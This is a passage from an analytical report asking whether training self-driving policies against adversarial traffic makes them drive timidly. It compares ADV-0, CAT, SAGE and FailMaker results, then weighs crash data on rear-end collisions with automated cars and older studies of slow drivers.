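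This tuning cut the number of unsolvable cases from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. These figures fit a total of 15,360 cases, or 32 proposed paths in each of 480 scenes. Only about 4% of the proposed paths were unsolvable before the tuning, but the share in actual training was probably higher because the system picks the path most likely to cause a collision. If the unsolvable paths had been scattered at random, about 72% of scenes would have contained at least one. They probably cluster in certain scenes, which would make that percentage lower.

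The average minimum time to collision barely changed, from 0.582 seconds before tuning to 0.577 after, and the variety of the paths barely changed either. The generator evidently didn't achieve solvability by making all its traffic gentler. But the average is weak evidence about the paths the tuning replaced, since changing 4% of cases would hardly affect it.

AlignADV also changes which scenes the policy practises. A separate network predicts the policy's chance of success in each scene, partly from the policy's actions in 149 standard situations. The system then draws scenes in proportion to the predicted chance of failure. This makes the solvability filter more important. Without it, the system would keep drawing unsolvable scenes, because the policy never gets better at them.

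### Wasted training or a timid policy?

Mei and colleagues trained policies on 382 recorded scenes and tested them on 98 others, with and without hostile traffic. The table gives averages over several training runs, with standard deviations. The system picked scenes at random in the first three rows, and the last three use the filtered generator.

| Training | Crash rate, ordinary | Route completion, ordinary | Crash rate, hostile | Route completion, hostile |
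|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay only | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% ± 1.99 | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 65.77% ± 1.05 |
| Unfiltered adversary | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% ± 1.53 | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 67.68% ± 2.39 |
| Filtered adversary | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% ± 1.14 | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 70.10% ± 1.54 |
| Filtered, scenes chosen by fixed difficulty | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 74.47% ± 2.44 | 35.50% ± 4.37 | 66.21% ± 3.69 |
| Filtered, scenes chosen by past results | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 77.13% ± 0.69 | 34.97% ± 1.85 | 69.22% ± 1.31 |
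| Filtered, scenes chosen by predicted failure | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% ± 1.54 | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 71.66% ± 1.93 |

Training against the unfiltered adversary raised the policy's route completion in ordinary traffic from 73.7% to 75.7% and lowered its crash rate. If unsolvable scenes had made the policy collapse into conservative driving, route completion should have fallen. Fewer crashes can raise route completion by themselves, so this doesn't rule out some timidity. But assuming both policies crashed equally far along the route, the one trained against the unfiltered adversary made less progress than the other in crash-free episodes only if the crashes came, on average, within the first 12% of the route.

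Filtering raised route completion further, to 77.8%, and lowered the crash rate by about one percentage point. That is about one crash in the 98 test scenes, which is well within the variation between training runs.

Learning speed improved more clearly. The policy needed about 950,000 steps to bring its crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16% with the unfiltered adversary, about 693,000 with the filtered one, and 564,000 when the system also chose scenes by predicted failure. Route completion passed 75% after about 858,000, 601,000 and 583,000 steps, respectively. We would expect this if unsolvable scenes waste training time. The unfiltered run reached the crash target just before its limit of a million steps, so a longer run might have closed some of the remaining gap. Longer training would be much less likely to help a policy that had settled into staying still.

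The filter may also have reduced timidity by removing scenes in which a crash was avoidable. Because the expert must complete 85% of the route, AlignADV rejects scenes in which the only safe action is to stop and stay stopped. In the merging example, such scenes made waiting the best policy. The experiment removes them along with the unavoidable crashes, so it can't show how much each contributed to the timidity.

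The pattern in the table that looks most like timidity comes from a policy trained on scenes filtered by a fixed measure of difficulty. In ordinary traffic, it crashed at almost the same rate as a policy trained on randomly chosen scenes, but its route completion was more than three points lower, so crashes are unlikely to explain the difference. The policy might have held back or left the road more often, and the variation between runs is large enough that the difference could partly be chance.

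Mei and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature Communications* for the claim that unsolvable scenes make policies conservative. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study. It found that training on both near misses and crashes works better than training on crashes alone, and improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at a test track. A near miss is a dangerous scene that the car got through, so the result supports including solvable scenes. But the university's account gives no figures for progress or hesitation.

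### Solvable for a driver who knows the future

An expert that knows what the other vehicles will do can solve scenes that an ordinary driver can't. For example, a van is waiting in a side road. In half of the training scenes it pulls out when the ego vehicle is too close to stop, and in the other half it stays where it is. The two kinds of scene look the same until the van moves. The expert passes every scene because it brakes early when the van is going to pull out and otherwise drives past at normal speed. A policy without that knowledge must either crash in half of the scenes or slow down for every van.

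In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi'}\big[\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\phi')\big]\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\phi'}\big[J(\pi,\phi')\big]$$

The left side allows a different policy for each scene, as the expert's foreknowledge does in effect, while the right side requires one policy to handle them all. A filter based on the left side would keep all the scenes with the van. With a large crash penalty, the policy would then learn to slow down every time, even if vans on real roads almost never pull out like this.

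STRIVE's second search has the same weakness, because it is also given the hostile vehicle's whole path. Asymmetric self-play came closer to a fair test. Zhang and colleagues saw that a teacher controlling every vehicle could coordinate them, or attack the student harder than it attacked itself, so they split the teacher into an adversary and a demonstrator. The demonstrator has the same network design as the student, and only the adversary receives the target's identity. They also replayed the adversary's actions so the demonstrator and the student would face the same attack.

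Without these two safeguards, the student collided in 1.3% of the emergencies rather than 8.8%, but in 0.29% of ordinary scenes rather than none. Zhang and colleagues explain that without them the teacher overestimated how solvable its scenes were, which had a similar effect to removing the solvability term. AlignADV's expert could cause the same kind of error, because its access to future information makes some scenes look easier than they are for the policy in training.

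## Do adversarially trained policies actually drive more timidly?

Adversarially trained policies mostly do not drive more timidly in simulated ordinary traffic. Policies trained against moderately hostile traffic usually get further along their routes than policies trained without it, and they crash less. The signs of timidity come from training against cruder or more numerous attackers, and nearly all of these signs have another possible explanation because hardly any studies measure hesitation itself. The main comparisons report route completion and crashes, and sometimes average speed or jerk, but not how long a policy waited to merge, which gaps it refused or how often it braked unnecessarily.

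### Replayed city traffic

The broadest comparison comes from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, which trains policies on 400 recorded scenes and tests them on 100 others. It compares five kinds of training traffic. The first is log replay. In the second, a hand-written rule bends a nearby vehicle's path so that it cuts off the ego vehicle or brakes hard in front of it. The third uses the method from *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which selects the predicted path most likely to hit the ego vehicle. The last two use versions of ADV-0, one with a fixed path generator and one whose generator keeps learning. The paper trains 30 policies on each kind of traffic, using six reinforcement learning algorithms with five random seeds each.

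The table's first numeric column shows the strength of the traffic, measured as the share of scenes in which it makes a replay-trained policy crash. The other two show how the newly trained policies drive in log replay, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Training traffic | Strength | Route completion, ordinary | Crash rate, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay only | 16.8% | 69.2% ± 3.5 | 20.9% ± 3.0 |
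| Hand-written attacks | 69.6% | 68.2% ± 3.2 | 20.1% ± 1.8 |
| CAT | 36.8% | 72.0% ± 1.4 | 18.3% ± 2.6 |
| ADV-0, fixed generator | 36.3% | 71.9% ± 2.0 | 16.7% ± 2.4 |
| ADV-0, learning generator | 40.7% | 74.2% ± 1.1 | 15.9% ± 1.9 |

Policies trained with the full version of ADV-0 completed five percentage points more of the route than replay-trained ones, and they did better under all six algorithms. AlignADV's unfiltered adversary had a similar but smaller effect. Fewer crashes alone would raise route completion, which could hide some hesitation, but the crash rates differ by only five percentage points. If both sets of policies crashed equally far along the route, at whatever point, that difference is too small to explain the whole gain, and the ADV-0 policies must also have made more progress in their crash-free episodes.

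That calculation leaves out departures from the road, which also end an episode. ADV-0's safety cost counts both crashes and departures, and it fell from 0.588 to 0.480, about twice the drop in crashes alone. If each episode contributes at most one failure, 59% of the replay-trained policies' episodes ended early, against 48% for ADV-0. This assumption can't hold exactly throughout the paper, because some planners have costs above one. If the failures came halfway along the route on average, the two groups made the same progress in episodes without a failure. If the failures came as early as the figures allow, the ADV-0 policies covered about one percentage point less of the route in those episodes. So most of ADV-0's gain probably comes from failing less often, with little change in pace.

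Only the hand-written attacks lowered ordinary route completion, and the one-point drop is well within the variation between runs. One of the six algorithms, the widely used PPO, accounts for the whole drop. With PPO, policies trained on these attacks covered 60.8% of the route and replay-trained policies covered 69.7%, although their crash rates were nearly equal, at 21.0% and 22.9%. With each of the other five algorithms, route completion for the two groups differed by no more than 1.4 points, and the policies trained on the attacks were slightly ahead in four of the five.

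A timid policy would produce figures like these. The gap is about three times its standard error, but it is also the largest of six such comparisons, and picking the largest tends to overstate the effect somewhat. The same policies had a higher safety cost than the replay-trained ones, 0.66 against 0.60, so they apparently left the road more often. That would explain roughly a third of the missing distance if they left the road halfway along on average. The rest could come from hesitation or from swerving off the road early.

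Hostile training can also make a policy bolder. In a further test with TD3, another of the six algorithms, the researchers tuned the generator only once, against the initial policy. Averaged over ordinary and hostile test traffic, the resulting policies completed 71.8% of the route, compared with 67.2% for replay-trained policies, but crashed in more episodes (37.8% versus 34.4%).

The testing method could conceal timidity, because the researchers tested the saved version of each policy that had done best in validation. If a policy drove well after 600,000 steps but had stopped merging by the end of training, the test would measure the earlier, bolder version. This matters more here than in ordinary training, since a policy may alternate between merging and waiting as it and its adversary adapt to each other. However, none of five ADV-0 runs that continued for two million steps diverged,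 which makes a wholesale collapse less likely.

### Smoother driving and faster plans

ADV-0 tested the policies on rare scenes of near-collisions, violent braking and unusual manoeuvres, found in 500 further segments of real traffic. In log replay, mean jerk, a measure of comfort, was 1.62 metres per second cubed for policies trained with ADV-0, 1.98 with CAT, 2.20 with the hand-written attacks and 2.72 with replay. The figures in reactive traffic were almost the same.

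A policy that often brakes for imaginary hazards should have high jerk, and all three kinds of adversarial training lowered it. But the comparison has no progress figures, so we can't tell whether the training made the car calmer or just slower. ADV-0 policies also kept larger margins, with an average minimum time to collision of 1.53 seconds in log replay against 0.98, but a car could gain that margin either by reading the traffic better or by hanging back. The scenes are also dangerous ones, and there are few of them. The rarer categories each make up a little over 3% of the segments, or about 16 or 17 scenes.

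The paper illustrates the improvement with a left turn, a sudden stop ahead and a cut-in. In each, the ADV-0 policy slows or yields in time while the other policy crashes. Yielding was right in those scenes, so they don't show whether the policy is timid enough to slow down even when the neighbouring car looks just as threatening but stays in its lane. Running matched pairs of scenes, with and without the cut-in, could easily test this.

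ADV-0's experiment with planners seems at first to be direct evidence that adversarial training makes a car drive more slowly. The researchers further trained two imitation-learned planners, PlanTF and SMART, against hostile traffic. The penalty for deviating from 10 metres per second rose by 19% for PlanTF and 8% for SMART. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* interprets this as a more conservative choice of speed for the sake of safety.

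The other figures for the same plans make that interpretation doubtful. Progress rose by 16% for PlanTF and 14% for SMART. If the progress score is in metres, PlanTF's average planned speed over its two-second horizon rose from about 7.8 to 9.0 metres per second, closer to the target of 10. The speed penalty can still rise if the speeds spread out, with some plans well above the target and others well below. Perhaps PlanTF became more cautious in some scenes and faster in others, but it didn't slow down overall. The change in its speed penalty, from 0.54 to 0.64, is also smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. In ordinary replayed traffic, both planners covered slightly more of the route after the extra training (73.8% against 72.7% for PlanTF, and 70.5% against 68.6% for SMART).

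### A slower car in hostile traffic

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* gives a clearer sign of timidity. It presents SAGE, a traffic generator with adjustable aggression, and reports average speed among its test results. The table shows how four kinds of policy drove in SAGE's most aggressive traffic.

| Training traffic | Route completion | Crash rate | Average speed | Average jerk |
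|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay only | 62% | 44% | 8.77 | 30.4 |
| Hand-written attacks | 50% | 33% | 5.99 | 30.5 |
| CAT | 58% | 37% | 6.85 | 31.8 |
| SAGE | 69% | 31% | 8.98 | 28.9 |

The policy trained on hand-written attacks drove 32% slower than the replay-trained one, and the CAT policy drove 22% slower. Both crashed less but still covered less of the route, probably in part because of their lower speed. Neither drove more smoothly, and the CAT policy had the highest jerk of the four, which is consistent with repeated stopping and starting.

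The SAGE policy was faster than either of these and crashed less, so such slow driving wasn't necessary in this traffic, though backing off may be the right response to a hostile car. SAGE's policy had an advantage because it trained on the same generator. But in CAT's traffic, which was new to both, the slower policy trained on hand-written attacks still made less progress and crashed more often. It completed 56.9% of the route and crashed in 34.8% of episodes, compared with 67.8% and 30.7% for SAGE's policy.

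The policy's caution helped only against the kind of attacker it had trained against. In traffic with hand-written attacks, it had the lowest crash rate of the four policies, 29.3% compared with 33.4% for SAGE, but its route completion was ten points lower. One would expect this from a policy that has learned to respond well to its training opponents and responds the same way to everyone else.

The slowness may not carry over to ordinary traffic. SAGE's own policy also did best overall in log replay, and the ADV-0 comparison found almost no loss of progress there for policies trained on the cruder attacks. Those policies may have learned to tell hostile cars from ordinary ones. Nominally similar training may also have produced quite different policies in the two papers. Tests in SAGE's traffic, which both papers ran, give some evidence of this. In the ADV-0 comparison, policies trained on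 hand-written attacks completed 64.2% of the route in that traffic, slightly more than the 62.5% completed by replay-trained ones. In SAGE's comparison, they completed twelve percentage points less of the route than replay-trained ones.

The choice of algorithm could account for part of this disagreement. The ADV-0 figures average over six algorithms. Under PPO alone, policies trained on hand-written attacks covered less of the route in SAGE's traffic than replay-trained ones (59.3% against 63.8%) but also crashed less (27.0% against 36.0%). The training schedule may also matter. ADV-0 used the same schedule of attack frequency and intensity for every adversarial method. SAGE made attacks gradually harsher and more frequent for its own policy, and it describes the attacks used to train the CAT policy and the policy trained on hand-written attacks as more static. A policy that meets the harshest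 traffic before it can drive may learn to stay out of the way and have little reason to unlearn this later.

CAT's theory also has a gap that could allow a slow policy. CAT aims to find the traffic that lowers the policy's return most, but in practice it searches for the traffic most likely to cause a collision. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if the policy keeps heading for its destination. A policy that has learned to stop breaks this assumption, and CAT then has the weakness of any adversary designed to cause crashes, whose objective gives no credit for making the car wait. CAT's reward is the distance covered towards the destination minus a penalty for a collision, so a stationary car scores zero, and how attractive that is depends on the penalty. This gap makes the low speed in SAGE's tests less surprising, though it doesn't show that the gap caused it.

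### Attackers on every side

Log replay can't show how a policy copes when other drivers respond to it. The most useful experiment on that question is a 2023 study of dense traffic by a different group, Zhang and colleagues, which compared two ways of making the surrounding drivers hostile.

The harsher one adapts an earlier method called FailMaker, which used one or two attackers. Here every background vehicle may be an attacker, and there can be dozens. As in the study's ordinary traffic, an angle sets how each driver weighs its own reward against someone else's, but in this case the other reward is always the ego vehicle's. The angle is drawn at random between −90° and 90°. A driver with a negative angle gains reward when the ego vehicle does badly, so on average half the surrounding drivers are hostile to some degree.

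The milder adversary can only deceive the background drivers. Zhang and colleagues first train these drivers to get along, where each one is given the weight that the others place on other people's progress, and then hold their driving behaviour fixed. The adversary gives them a false value for the ego vehicle's weight, which changes how they treat it. At the bottleneck, for example, a driver slows down and occupies the lane that the ego vehicle wanted. The drivers obstruct the ego vehicle somewhat, but they still try to reach their own destinations.

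To see how strong the two adversaries are, Zhang and colleagues tested each against a policy trained among the cooperative drivers.

| Success rate | Cooperative drivers | Deceived drivers | FailMaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 87.2% | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| Bottleneck | 91.2% | 85.2% | 2.4% |
| Merge | 84.8% | 80.2% | 8.4% |
| Roundabout | 87.8% | 84.7% | 17.0% |

They then trained new policies against each adversary and tested them in four kinds of ordinary reactive traffic, with 2,000 episodes for every combination of policy, place and traffic. The FailMaker-trained policy did worst. Excluding policies tested in the traffic they had trained in, the policy trained among deceived drivers had the highest success rate at all four places and nearly always the highest speed. It also did better than the policy trained among the same drivers without the deception, which is the cleanest comparison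 in the study because only the adversary differs.

One of the four test conditions resembled the winning policy's training, since it used the same cooperative drivers without the deception. But the policy also led in the other three, which used traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model and two kinds of learned traffic from other groups.

It is harder to tell whether the FailMaker-trained policy was timid, because these tests report success and speed but not the safety rate. Without it, we can't subtract the success rate from the safety rate to count the cars that got stuck. Zhang and colleagues blame excessively strong attacks for leaving the policy fragile around interactive drivers it hadn't seen before, but a fragile policy might either freeze at a merge or drive into someone.

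Lack of practice may also explain why the FailMaker-trained policy failed at merges, and it is a simpler explanation than timidity. FailMaker's drivers had the lowest success rates in almost every setting, and vehicles that crash disappear from the simulation. A policy trained there seldom sees a queue moving normally or a driver slowing to let it in. The study's other results suggest that this matters, because among the policies trained without an adversary, those from more efficient traffic generally did better elsewhere.

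### Why the experiments disagree

The strength of the adversary explains much of the difference in timidity. ADV-0 makes one vehicle hostile and keeps its path plausible, while FailMaker can surround the car. The hand-written attacks also come from a single vehicle, but their motion is the least physically plausible. Against a learned policy, SAGE's penalty for implausible motion was 114 for the hand-written attacks and 2.5 for SAGE's most aggressive setting. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* warns that training on possible but extremely unlikely behaviour could make a policy overly conservative, and the slow policy in its own tests fits that warning.

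In ADV-0's test of the adversary temperature, a moderate setting also worked best (τ = 0.1). At τ = 5, the traffic no longer reliably exposed the policy's weaknesses. Performance also fell near zero, where the generator always takes the worst path. ADV-0 suggests that an overly aggressive attacker overwhelms the policy early in training. That explanation leaves open whether the policies trained near zero drove slowly or just crashed more, so the result is evidence against pure worst-case training but doesn't show that such training causes timidity.

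Differences in the reward may matter as much. ADV-0 deducts only 10 points for a crash, which in the earlier merging example made it worth going even when a crash was certain. Training with this reward was unlikely to produce a car that prefers to wait, however hostile the traffic. Its reassuring results are therefore weak evidence about training with a heavy crash penalty, which a company worried about real crashes would presumably want.

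Zhang and colleagues' study of dense traffic used a reward with a different balance. At each step the car earns between −1 at a standstill and +1 at top speed, and a failure costs a great deal more than one step. They don't give the ratio, so suppose a failure costs 100. Their discount factor is 0.9 per step, which makes a permanent standstill worth −10 and permanent driving at top speed worth +10. If p is the chance of an immediate crash, going beats waiting when

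$$10(1-p)-100p>-10,\qquad\text{that is, when } p<0.18$$

Even a reward that penalises standing still can make waiting the better choice once the risk passes 18%. In FailMaker's merge, policies that had not trained against it failed about nine times in ten. A policy trained in that traffic would have good reason to wait, unless the attackers also ram stationary cars. With ADV-0's reward, it would probably learn to keep going in the same traffic.

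There is little evidence that ADV-0 avoids timidity because its adversary also gains when the policy stalls. Even choosing the attack by the true return, after simulating every candidate, caused a failure without a collision in only 23% of test cases, compared with 54% for crashes. Choosing at random from the original paths caused such failures in 7%. These failures include leaving the road as well as stalling, so the policy probably met few attacks whose main effect was to hold it up. The small crash penalty seems a likelier reason why the policy keeps moving.

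The baselines were also weak. The replay-trained policies crashed in a fifth of ordinary nine-second scenes, and judging by the cost figures, more than half of their episodes may have ended in some failure. A policy that poor has much more to gain from extra practice than it could lose through caution. Hostile traffic provides that practice by turning 400 recorded scenes into many more, and ADV-0's evolving generator did narrow the gap between performance on training scenes and on new ones. The balance could be different for a policy that already drives competently, but even the imitation-trained planners, which started with some skill, crashed in 22% and 26% of ordinary scenes before the extra training.

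The scenes also limit which failures the test can reveal. They last nine seconds, which is too short to tell a pause from a permanent stall. Nobody gives way in log replay, so the ordinary test doesn't penalize a policy that has never learned to go when another driver lets it in. That policy would do much worse at a busy merge where drivers do make room. Zhang and colleagues' reactive traffic, in which the FailMaker-trained policy came last, is much closer to those conditions.

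## Does a hesitant or slow car cause crashes?

Braking hard for no visible reason can cause a rear-end crash, and US regulators have investigated automated cars after such crashes. Other drivers often run into the back of automated cars, but the available figures don't show that this happens to them more often than to cars with human drivers. Steady slow driving seems to add little or no risk on ordinary roads, but a large difference in speed probably adds risk on a motorway or at a merge.

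The companies have published too little for outsiders to know whether any car now on the road uses a driving policy trained against worst-case traffic. Crash records can therefore help show how dangerous timid driving is, but not why a car drives timidly.

### When the driver behind runs out of time

Suppose an automated car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) brakes to a halt for a hazard that isn't there. Another car is following 1.5 seconds behind, which at that speed is 30 metres. Both cars brake equally hard, but the second one carries on at full speed until its driver reacts. The two braking distances cancel out, so the gap that remains once both cars have stopped is

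$$\text{gap}=v\,(h-r)$$

where v is the starting speed, h is the following time and r is the reaction time. A driver who reacts in 1.0 second stops with 10 metres to spare. One who takes 2.0 seconds would need 10 metres more than there are, and hits the car in front. The follower hits whenever the reaction time is longer than the 1.5-second following time, whether the two cars brake gently or hard.

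Harder braking makes the impact worse. If both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, the slower-reacting driver hits the automated car 3.5 seconds after it began braking, at about 11 metres per second. At 3 metres per second squared, the collision comes after 6 seconds with a speed difference of only 6 metres per second, and the driver has had longer to steer around. The follower also has less time to react if the automated car brakes harder than the car behind can. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the follower at 6, the driver has to react within about 1.1 seconds to avoid a collision.

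The following driver can often react early to a real hazard, because they can see the same red light or child at the kerb. When the hazard exists only in the automated car's software, their first warning is the brake lights. But brief braking is much less dangerous than a full stop. If the automated car slows and then holds its new speed, the gap shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by the following driver's reaction time. With the two-second reaction time, slowing from 20 to 10 metres per second shortens the 30-metre gap by 20 metres, so the cars don't collide.

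### How often other drivers hit automated cars from behind

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars to report every crash that causes damage, however slight. According to Jang (2026) in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Favarò and colleagues found that in most of the crashes reported from September 2014 to March 2017, another vehicle rear-ended the automated car, usually when the automated car was stopped or nearly stopped.

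The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began collecting similar reports nationwide in 2021. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,437 reported crashes of automated light vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025. About 31% were rear-end crashes, and in 97% of those, the automated vehicle was hit from behind.

The rear-end share of a car's crashes is a poor measure of how dangerous its driving is. In Wiacek's data, the share was about 25% for cars with nobody at the wheel and 57% for cars with a safety driver and the automation engaged. This difference could arise even if driverless cars were hit from behind just as often per mile, because they also had proportionally more crashes of other kinds, such as vehicles reversing into them or scraping past them, which lower the rear-end share. Conversely, when a car gets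 better at avoiding other crashes, its rear-end share rises even if it is hit from behind no more often than before.

### Compared with human drivers

To tell whether other drivers hit automated cars more often than they hit human-driven ones, researchers need the number of miles driven. Among US operators, only Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes enough mileage data. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who work at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways. Because companies report even trivial contact, the researchers read each crash description and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo.

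| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Side impacts and angled crashes | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The last two rows count only crashes between two vehicles. Waymo's cars were hit from behind in 20% of their crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers, but this happened to Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile. The share was higher because Waymo's rate of other crashes was even further below the human rate.

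The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval narrowly includes no difference. The roads may also have differed. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of the human ones. If Waymo's cars also drove a larger share of their miles on such streets, that alone could have led to fewer impacts serious enough to report.

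Waymo's own figures cover far more driving, 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had 169 over the same distance in the same areas. That is 48% fewer, or between 36% and 58% fewer allowing for chance in the count of 88. This is the smallest reduction the company lists for any type of injury crash. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes overall, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

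These figures combine crashes in which the Waymo car was in front with those in which it was behind. A two-vehicle rear-end crash has one car in each position, so human drivers would be in front in about 85 of the expected 169. Waymo's cars were in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, and in Wiacek's data, driverless cars were in front in 256 of 262. If similar proportions hold for Waymo's 88 crashes, other vehicles hit its cars from behind between 76 and 86 times, which is close to the 85 expected for human drivers. On this estimate, most of the 48% reduction comes from Waymo's cars rarely running into other vehicles.

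The estimate also depends on how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police and raises the human figure to match. Without that correction, the expected number of human-driven cars hit from behind would be about 57, and Waymo's cars would look worse than human drivers. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, which need less guesswork. It had 34 such front-to-rear crashes and would expect 57 from human drivers. By the same reasoning, Waymo's cars were hit from behind in 29 to 33 of these crashes, compared with an expected 28 or 29 for human drivers. With numbers this small, any difference could easily be chance.

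The two sources together suggest that other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars about as often as they rear-end other cars, or somewhat less often. Neither shows that Waymo's cars are rear-ended more often, though the newer data don't rule out a modest increase.

The evidence is thinner for other companies. Jang compares how often automated cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hits them, which doesn't require mileage data. Across all US operators, that ratio was 0.12 (95% interval 0.05–0.23) in driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag. For human-driven cars it is 1. A low ratio could mean that automated cars seldom hit others, or that others hit them too often. Teoh and colleagues' rates show that the first explanation holds for Waymo, whose cars hit others 91% less often. Without the dominant operator, Jang's ratio was still 0.14, but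 the interval ran from 0 to 0.45, and nobody can check the cause without mileage data.

### How many of these crashes come from hesitation

Even if automated cars are hit only as often as human drivers, their hesitation could still be causing crashes. Perhaps an attentive car that brakes early and smoothly should be hit much less often than a human driver, but needless braking cancels out the benefit. To find out, researchers would need to know what the car was doing in the seconds before each impact and whether it had a good reason.

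Wiacek recorded how driverless cars were moving when another vehicle hit them from behind. 78% were stationary, 13% were moving at a steady lower speed and 9% were slowing down. For cars with a safety driver aboard, the figures were 68%, 15% and 17%. The braking example above best fits the slowing cars, which make up about one in eight of the two groups combined. But the slowing category would include any car braking for a red light and leave out any car that had stopped needlessly a second before the impact. The analysts also recorded what the car was responding to, using the categories red lights, stop signs, traffic jams, yielding, slowing for another road user and "other". None of these separates out braking for no reason.

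Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated car was or might have been the main contributor in seven of 53 rear-end crashes serious enough to report. These crashes involved automated cars from all operators, with or without a safety driver. The automated car was the one behind in only three of the 53, so in at least four crashes it was in front and may have been chiefly responsible. That is about 8% of the 50 crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car. Possible reasons include needless braking and a badly judged lane change.

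These judgements rely on descriptions written by the operators. Jang used a language model to work out from such descriptions which vehicle struck the other. Recorded contact points showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them, which Jang attributes to the operators' wording. Three researchers reading carefully may do better, but the wording could mislead them too.

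Jang also considered whether abrupt braking was distorting the ratio of 0.12, and concluded that the data don't show such a distortion. In rear-end crashes, automated cars were stationary at impact 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. These figures are weak support for Jang's conclusion, because a car that brakes abruptly may well still be moving when the driver behind hits it, and a larger share of the automated cars were moving.

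In other kinds of crash, automated cars were standing still far more often than human-driven ones. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of automated cars were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven cars. Hesitation could explain some of this difference, but so could taxi work. Among the sideswiped driverless cars that Wiacek identified, 24% were picking up passengers and another 10% were parked.

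Some harm is missing from all of these counts. Waymo includes crashes in which its car stops unexpectedly and another vehicle hits it, but leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. If a Waymo car brakes for no reason, the car behind it stops in time, and a third car hits the second, Waymo doesn't count the crash. The police data also leave out cars that weren't in the collision, so the comparison is fair only if automated and human-driven cars set off such crashes equally often.

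### Official investigations of unexpected braking

NHTSA's largest case of this kind against an automated driving feature concerned Tesla's driver assistance, which leaves a person in charge and able to override the car. NHTSA opened the investigation in February 2022 after reviewing owners' complaints and closed it on 29 June 2026. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the case covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 and involved about 25,900 incidents, with no crashes or injuries.

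If those records are complete, the chance of a crash per incident was probably below about 1 in 8,600. That fits the calculation above, in which a brief loss of speed usually leaves the following driver enough room. In a driverless car, nobody can press the accelerator when the car brakes for no reason, so the same fault could last longer.

Two cases about robotaxis did involve crashes. In December 2022 the agency began investigating Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, after other vehicles ran into Cruise cars that braked hard. It closed the case in 2024, when Cruise recalled about 1,200 cars to change their software. In 2024 the agency also began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two motorcyclists ran into the back of test cars that braked suddenly and were slightly injured. It closed that case too, after Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 for a software update.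 These cases are the most direct evidence that needless braking by automated cars can hurt people, but they don't show how often it does.

### Do slow drivers crash more?

David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads did much to establish the belief that slow drivers are dangerous. In 1964 he compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers who had crashed on main rural highways with the speeds of ordinary traffic on those roads. The crash rate followed a U-shaped curve, lowest for drivers going slightly faster than average and rising steeply for those going much faster or much slower. In 1968 Cirillo found a similar curve for crashes between vehicles travelling in the same direction on US Interstate highways.

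Solomon measured the speeds of ordinary traffic, but for the crashed cars he relied largely on estimates made after the crash. White and Nelson pointed out in 1970 that errors in such estimates could produce a U-shaped curve by themselves. If speed had no effect on risk and 1% of drivers were very slow, about 10 of every 1,000 drivers who crashed would be very slow. If the crash reports wrongly described 3% of the other 990 as very slow, the count would rise to about 40, and very slow drivers would appear to crash four times as often as they really do.

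Turning vehicles also distorted the curve. A car that has slowed to turn into a driveway is briefly one of the slowest on the road, and if someone hits it, the crash counts as one involving a slow car. West and Dunn measured speeds with sensors in an Indiana highway and reported in 1971 that the curve became much flatter when they excluded turning vehicles.

Later work in and around Adelaide, Australia, avoided both problems. Kloeden and colleagues reconstructed the speeds of crashed cars and compared them with the speeds of other cars at the same places under similar conditions. In their 1997 study of streets with a 60 km/h limit, the risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit, while slower cars showed no clear increase in risk. Their 2001 study of rural roads found no increase for slow cars either.

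This removes most of the case against people who drive slowly. It applies less to a car that hesitates, because the Adelaide study included only cars that were travelling freely before the crash, not cars that were braking or pulling out. Turning cars did have crashes, and excluding them is right for a study of people who choose to drive slowly. But a car that slows for an imaginary hazard is more like a turning car, although it doesn't signal first.

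### Slow traffic and slow cars

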